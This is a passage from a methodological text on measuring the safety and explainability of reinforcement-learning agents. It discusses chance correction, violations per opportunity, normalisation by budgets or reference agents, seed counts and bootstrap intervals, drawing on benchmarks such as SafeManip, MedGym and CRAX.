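Corrected accuracy also depends on the choice of c. People who read the next-action sentences identified the agent trained to survive in 46.5% of cases, which gives a corrected accuracy of 0.29 if c is 25%. But they chose "survive" in 36% of all their answers, and setting c to 36% lowers the corrected accuracy to 0.16. The hospital robot drives on at 99% of steps. A person who predicts 99.5% of its actions would score 0.99 if c were 25%, the accuracy of guessing evenly among four actions, but 0.50 if c were 99%, the accuracy of always answering "drive on".

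A score below zero may mean that an explanation misleads people. For each of the four Ms. Pac-Man agents, the goal people chose most often after seeing a saliency map was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a goal. However, random guessing would produce this pattern about a third of the time (0.75⁴ = 32%), so the evidence for systematic misreading is weak.

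Chance correction doesn't remove differences in difficulty, which also depend on how similar the options are.

### Counting the chances to fail

Suppose two robots each make 100 deliveries. The first takes the main corridor, passes 200 people and drives too close to 4 of them. The second takes quiet back corridors, passes 20 people and drives too close to 2. The second robot has half as many violations per delivery, but it drives too close to 10% of the people it passes, compared with 2% for the first.

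Both figures are useful. Choosing a quiet route does make deliveries safer, and the hospital benefits as long as the back corridors stay open. If builders close them and the second robot has to pass 200 people, as the first does, then at its past rate it would commit about 20 violations per 100 deliveries, five times the first robot's number.

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, built a benchmark around the rate per opportunity. They tested seven robot policies, most of them fine-tuned on human demonstrations, in two simulators. RoboCasa365 has 50 kitchen tasks and LIBERO has 40 tabletop tasks. The safety rules are written in a temporal logic for recordings of finite length. One rule requires that once the robot grasps an object, it holds the object steadily until it lets go. The start of a grasp is a triggered event, because it gives the robot a chance to keep the rule or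 break it. The main score is

violations per triggered event = violations ÷ triggered events

A program checks the recording against each rule, step by step. Normally such a program can record only one violation, because a rule that says "always" stays broken for the rest of the episode. Huang and colleagues therefore give each rule a recovery condition. When the robot meets this condition, the program starts checking the rule again and can count further violations.

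They also measure coverage. Human demonstrations of a task trigger a set of rules, and coverage is the share of those rules that the robot also triggers. Low coverage shows that a robot with no violations did only a small part of the task. For example, a robot that never picks up a cup cannot drop it.

#### What the new denominator changes

A drop in violations can reflect fewer triggered events rather than safer behavior. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of the robot model GR00T N1.5 trained on different data, with success rates ranging from 17.8% to 54.7%. Over that range, violations and triggered events both fell by 26%, and violations per event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055.

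The better-trained robot may still have been safer. An unintended contact triggers the collision rule, so a robot that bumps into more objects has a larger denominator, and its violation rate falls if most of the bumps are brief. Training on demonstrations of the test tasks halved the number of collision events, which is an improvement. Collisions and the checks at the start of an action make up 88% of all triggered events in this comparison, so they largely determine the combined rate. Among the separate rates, violations per grasp fell from 0.044 to 0.025, while violations per transfer into a container rose from 0.038 to 0.082.

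In this benchmark, weaker policies triggered more events because they dropped things, tried again and knocked into objects. The usual concern about exposure is the opposite, that a timid policy looks safe because it triggers few events. Across both simulators, the correlation between events per episode and success was −0.97. Dividing violations by events therefore tends to make weak policies look safer here, but the policies ranked in the same order by violations per event as by the share of episodes with a violation.

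Dividing by events rather than episodes made more difference when Huang and colleagues compared types of danger and lengths of task. In the kitchen tasks, collisions were much more frequent than unstable releases, mainly because each episode had 8.3 to 18.8 collision events and only 1.5 to 2.2 releases. The risk per event was similar. From the shortest kitchen tasks to the longest, the share of episodes with a violation rose by a factor of five, from 12% to 60%, while violations per event rose by a factor of two and a half, from about 0.03 to 0.075. Long tasks are thus riskier partly because they contain more chances to fail and partly because the robots are more likely to fail at each one.

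The number of violations per event can exceed 1, so it is not always a probability. For the contamination rule, it ranged from 1.15 to 1.96, because one contact with raw food can lead to several violations before the robot cleans its gripper.

### Scoring on a common clock

Policies that choose when to act raise a related problem. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) simulated the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using models fitted to hospital records. Each policy makes 20 treatment decisions in 96 hours, either every 4.8 hours (fixed timing) or at intervals it chooses itself, from half an hour to 36 hours (adaptive timing).

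Suppose a patient is in danger for 10 of the 96 hours. A policy with fixed timing makes about 2 of its 20 decisions during those hours, while an adaptive policy that checks every hour while the patient is in danger makes 10 of its 20. If researchers scored safety only at decision times, the patient would appear to be in danger 10% of the time under the first policy and 50% under the second. An adaptive policy that made no decisions during the dangerous hours would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues avoid this by measuring safety on the same grid of hours for every policy. During training, however, their cost limit applies only at decision times, so a policy could learn to meet it without protecting the patient in between.

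Effectiveness is measured with SOFA, an organ failure score for which lower is better. Safe time is the share of the 96 hours in which the patient's blood lactate, a warning sign in sepsis, stays below 4 mmol/L. Each policy was trained on a model of the test patient, on a group of patients with similar responses, or on all the training patients. The first kind is mainly a reference point, because it trains on the same simulated patient it later treats.

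| Policy trained on | SOFA, fixed | SOFA, adaptive | Safe time, fixed | Safe time, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test patient | 6.41 | 6.20 | 97.46% | 95.99% |
| Similar patients | 7.23 | 7.16 | 91.45% | 88.37% |
| All training patients | 7.96 | 7.45 | 89.15% | 89.40% |

With adaptive timing, the policy trained on similar patients had a better SOFA score than the one trained on all patients, but about one percentage point less safe time. Adaptive timing improved SOFA in all three rows but reduced safe time in two of them.

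These reversals may be due to chance. Safe time varied so much among the 70 patients that both adaptive averages have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues trained each policy only once. The results are a good reason to report effectiveness and safety separately, but they don't establish which policy is safer.

In a second set of simulated patients, who have low blood pressure, the scores depend heavily on the definition of safe time. The target range is 65 to 80 mmHg, but safe time counts every hour at or above 65, so a policy that pushed blood pressure far too high would not be penalized. With fixed timing, the policy trained on similar patients kept blood pressure at 81 mmHg on average, just above the target, and had 76.6% safe time. With adaptive timing, the average was 73 mmHg, well within the target, and safe time was 61.8%. These results come from only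 10 test patients.

### Dividing costs by a reference

A cost of 50 may be very poor in one environment and excellent in another, so researchers often divide each cost by a reference value before averaging across environments. The reference can be the cost budget or the cost of an unconstrained agent trained on reward alone.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 25 | 10 | |
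| Cost of the unconstrained agent | 50 | 200 | |
| Cost of agent A | 25 | 20 | 22.5 |
| Cost of agent B | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |
| A, divided by budget | 1.00 | 2.00 | **1.50** |
| B, divided by budget | 2.00 | 0.50 | **1.25** |
| A, divided by unconstrained cost | 0.50 | 0.10 | **0.30** |
| B, divided by unconstrained cost | 1.00 | 0.025 | **0.51** |

Agent B scores better than agent A when researchers divide each agent's cost by the budget, but worse when they divide it by the unconstrained cost. In environment 2, both agents remove at least 90% of the unconstrained cost, so dividing by it gives them nearly the same score, even though A's cost is twice its budget and B's is half.

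Dividing the cost by the budget helps a hospital decide whether a robot is acceptable, while dividing it by the unconstrained cost helps a researcher measure how much danger a training method removes. An average across environments can still hide a breach of the budget. B's cost in environment 1 is twice the budget, but its low cost in environment 2 partly offsets this when the budget-scaled scores are averaged. If researchers count only the excess over the budget, A scores 0 and 1 in environments 1 and 2, B scores 1 and 0, and they tie.

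With a geometric mean, the choice of reference values doesn't affect the ranking, because they scale both agents' means by the same factor. The mean is √(25 × 20) = 22.4 for A and √(50 × 5) = 15.8 for B, so B ranks first. But an agent with zero cost in one environment would get a perfect overall score, however much harm it did in the others.

#### The choices in CRAX

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven safe learning algorithms and an unconstrained one, PPO, on eight simulated robot tasks with three levels of difficulty. Using the same cost budget of 25 per episode throughout is simple, but episodes range from 200 to 2,000 steps. If every unsafe step had a cost of 1, a robot could stay within budget while being unsafe for 12.5% of the shortest episodes but only 1.25% of the longest.

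The same budget is also much stricter on some tasks than others. At the easiest level, unconstrained PPO has a cost of 15 in a task where a walker has to avoid hazards on a path, and 1,153 in a task where a humanoid has to obey a speed limit. On two of the eight tasks, PPO stays within the budget even though its training ignores safety. It also has the highest reward on one of them, so it has a win in the summary table.

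That table counts a method as the winner of a task if it has the highest reward among the methods with a cost below 25. In a navigation task called Point Goal, the algorithm FOCOPS earned the highest reward (37.2) at a cost of 25.1, and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. PPO won because a difference of 0.2 in average cost put the two methods on opposite sides of the limit, so the result is little help in choosing between the two robots.

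To measure safety during training, Tomilin and colleagues divide the average excess over the budget by the budget. To measure the speed of learning, they divide reward by the best final reward any constrained method reached on that task. They leave out unconstrained PPO because its high rewards would push the other scores towards zero on tasks where acting safely means giving up a lot of reward. With this kind of reference, a method's score depends on which other methods are in the comparison.

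Dividing each reward by the best reward any method earns on that task can make the ranking of two methods depend on a third. Suppose method X earns 60 and 100 on two tasks and method Y earns 100 and 50. Their normalized scores average 0.80 and 0.75. Adding a third method that earns 0 and 200 raises the best reward on the second task to 200. X's average then falls to 0.55 and Y's to 0.63, so Y ranks above X even though their rewards are the same as before.

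#### Random agents, experts and people as references

Kohler and colleagues used two references for return, with a formula like the one for guessing:

normalised return = (return − random agent's return) ÷ (expert's return − random agent's return)

A policy that scores 0.5 is halfway between random behaviour and the expert network, but it isn't necessarily half as useful as the expert. For example, a robot that carries a parcel only halfway to the ward hasn't delivered it.

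Human performance can also serve as a reference. Huang and colleagues ran their rule checker on recordings of humans operating the robots. On RoboCasa365, the policies broke 6.6% of the rules checked and the humans broke 0.73%. On LIBERO, the figures were 0.8% and 0.10%. The policies broke rules about eight times as often on RoboCasa365 as on LIBERO, but their rate was a similar multiple of the human rate on both, about nine times on RoboCasa365 and eight times on LIBERO. The LIBERO multiple is imprecise because the human recordings contained only 8 violations.

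### How the environment affects a score

Some environments lead to poor scores for almost any policy. Kohler and colleagues measured two proxies, the size and inference time of distilled policies. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict both proxies from properties of the environment. They then calculated how much each property contributed to the predictions.

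| Fact about the environment | Importance for inference time | Importance for policy size |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values in a state | 80.87 | 35.52 |
| Length of the expert's episodes | 11.39 | 9.28 |
| Expert's return above the level that counts as solved | 1.15 | 17.37 |
| Expert's return | 1.51 | 16.80 |
| Return that counts as solved | 1.41 | 14.26 |
| Return of a random agent | 2.26 | 4.75 |
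| Number of actions | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The number of values in a state accounted for most of the predictive power for inference time and was also the most important predictor of policy size. Much of this is arithmetic, because for each action a linear policy needs one weight per input plus one constant. That makes 9 numbers in Mountain Car, which has 2 inputs and 3 actions, and 1,812 in the version of Breakout that lists the objects on the screen, which has 452 inputs and 4 actions. The Breakout policy would seem far less readable if judged by raw size alone, although both policies are linear, the simplest form available.

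The regression doesn't show how strongly each fact would affect a new environment, because the study included only 16 environments, and the ones with the most inputs were all Atari games, which differ from the others in many ways. The result is still a good reason to compare policies within one environment, or to divide each policy's size by the size of a linear policy for the same task. Researchers should also report the return. None of the distilled policies solved the game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, so a small policy for it would be easy to read but would play badly.

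The relation between two scores can also change with the environment. On LIBERO, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations per event, so the more capable policies were safer. On RoboCasa365, the correlation was +0.66. They conclude that capability and safety are separate, and that the most capable policies can be the least safe on complex tasks. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second relies on results from only five policies on RoboCasa365, too few for a correlation of 0.66 to be statistically significant.

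Even environments with the same name may differ. CRAX's version of Point Goal has more goals and denser hazards than the Safety-Gymnasium original, so Tomilin and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two. They also matched the two benchmarks as closely as they could on one task, in which a four-legged robot has to keep to a speed limit. With the same type of algorithm, agents in both versions reached a reward of about 3,000 and a cost near the budget of 25, but the CRAX agent took about 1.0 million steps and the Safety-Gymnasium agent about 1.9 million. The physics and the details of the algorithm still differed, so a researcher who compared learning speeds across the two benchmarks could mistake a difference in software for a better method.

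### Erratic agents and unfamiliar states

An explanation can also score badly because of the agent it explains. Suppose a poorly trained robot veers left around people 60% of the time and right 40% of the time, for no reason that anyone can see in the state. Nobody can predict more than 60% of these choices. If people with an explanation get 58% right and guessing gives 50%, the usual correction gives 0.16, which looks poor. With m as the highest accuracy that anyone could reach,

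accuracy between chance and the ceiling = (p − c) ÷ (m − c)

This gives 0.8. A researcher can calculate m by averaging the probability of the policy's most likely action over the tested states.

This doesn't help with a deterministic agent that reacts to irrelevant details such as the pattern of the floor tiles. Its actions are predictable in principle, so m is 100%, but no short explanation could cover them. For a fair comparison, researchers should test every explanation method on the same agents and report the results for each agent. They should include some weak agents, because engineers mostly need explanations when an agent misbehaves.

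Agents also visit different states. If a robot never goes near anyone, a surrogate tree that always drives on may match 100% of its actions, compared with 99% for the ordinary hospital robot. The tree would score higher because the states were easier to match, not because it explained the robot better.

Researchers can test all the agents on one shared set of states, as Towers and colleagues did with 20 game screens. But for each agent, 15 of those screens came from other agents' games. An agent trained to lose its lives quickly may seldom reach a nearly empty maze, so its behaviour there may reveal little about its usual play. Researchers can check whether this affects the results by reporting them separately for the shared states and for each agent's own states.

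Researchers need to check that the scores they compare come from the same agent. *SafeManip* reports results for the model π0 in both simulators, but uses a differently fine-tuned network in each. A difference between the two scores could therefore come from the tasks or from the fine-tuning.

### Seeds, averages and intervals

Training the same algorithm twice on the same task usually produces two different policies. Training starts from random weights and involves random exploration, both controlled by a number called the seed. Running more test episodes gives a more precise score for one policy, but an engineer has to train with more seeds to see what the algorithm would produce next time.

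Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their eight algorithms with 20 seeds on every task at the easiest level. They calculated the 95% confidence interval of the final scores for different numbers of seeds and expressed its half-width as a percentage of the average score.

| Seeds | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With three seeds, the intervals of most algorithms overlapped for much of training. The number of seeds needed varies a lot between tasks. After ten seeds, the interval's half-width was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. An interval can also be narrow by chance. On two tasks it was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

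#### Averages that leave out the worst runs

Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues (2021) proposed better ways to summarise a small number of runs, and Kohler and colleagues used their software. One of these summaries is the interquartile mean, which is the average of the scores left after discarding the lowest and highest quarters. This prevents one lucky run from making an algorithm look excellent.

The interquartile mean can be dangerous as a measure of safety. Suppose an engineer trains the hospital robot with eight seeds, and the policies have average costs of 10, 12, 14, 15, 15, 16, 18 and 300. The ordinary mean is 50 and the interquartile mean is 15. If the budget is 25, the algorithm fails by the ordinary mean but passes easily by the interquartile mean, even though one of the eight runs produced a robot with an average cost twelve times the budget. The interquartile mean is suitable for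 return, but a safety report should also give the worst run or the share of runs over the budget.

#### Bootstrap intervals

To calculate a bootstrap interval, researchers draw a new sample of the same size from the existing scores, with repeats allowed, and compute its average. They do this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. With several environments, they can use a stratified bootstrap, which draws separately within each environment so that each keeps its share of the sample.

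The bootstrap needs few assumptions about the scores, but it can only resample observed results. If one training run in eight fails badly, an experiment with three seeds will miss such failures 67% of the time, and the interval won't reflect them. A stratified interval also treats the environments as fixed, so it doesn't show how an algorithm would do on a new task.

#### Settings and the cost of careful comparison

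An algorithm's settings can affect its score more than the random seed does. PPO's clip setting limits how much the policy changes in each update. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on a block-pushing task, the rewards of three PPO-based methods rose from 25–34 to about 81. This moved all three from behind FOCOPS, which earned about 50, to well ahead of it. The tests used only three seeds, but the change was large and similar for all three methods. A comparison is therefore weak evidence if researchers tune their own method and leave its rivals on default settings.

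Choosing the policy with the highest score out of many also inflates that score, because a top score usually reflects luck as well as quality. Kohler and colleagues dealt with this by selecting the best policy of each type, running it for 100 new episodes, and reporting only the scores from those episodes.

Scott Jordan and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous benchmarking often takes too much computing, and that researchers should also run experiments designed to find out why an algorithm works. Faster simulators reduce the computing time. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full evaluation in two weeks on one graphics processor and estimate that it would have taken almost a year in Safety-Gymnasium. Faster simulators don't make user studies cheaper, however. Experiments that explain results are also still needed, because running more seeds can establish that FOCOPS earns more reward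 than a rival on one task but not what causes the difference.

### What a comparable report must state

Readers can compare scores from different studies only if they know how the researchers obtained each one. A report on the hospital robot would need the following details.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | The simulator's version, ten corridor layouts, 200 steps per episode |
| Agent | The exact network, its training data, its settings and how the engineers chose them |
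| Cost and budget | A cost of 1 for each step on which the robot drives on within a metre of a person; a budget of 0.1 per episode, undiscounted |
| Opportunities | The number of people the robot passed, as well as the number of episodes |
| References | The cost of an unconstrained robot in the same corridors; people's accuracy from guessing and with no explanation |
| States | Whether the researchers tested the explanation on this robot's own runs or on a shared set |
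| Training runs | The number of seeds, the episodes for each and the score of every run |

The raw scores matter most, because readers can use them to calculate the others. If researchers publish only that agents A and B average 1.50 and 1.25 times their budgets, readers can't tell that A does better on a different scale. With the four original costs, the budgets and the costs of an unconstrained agent, they can work out both comparisons. Towers and colleagues published every participant's answers, and Kohler and colleagues published the measurements for all their policies, so other researchers can recalculate their results with a different correction or average.
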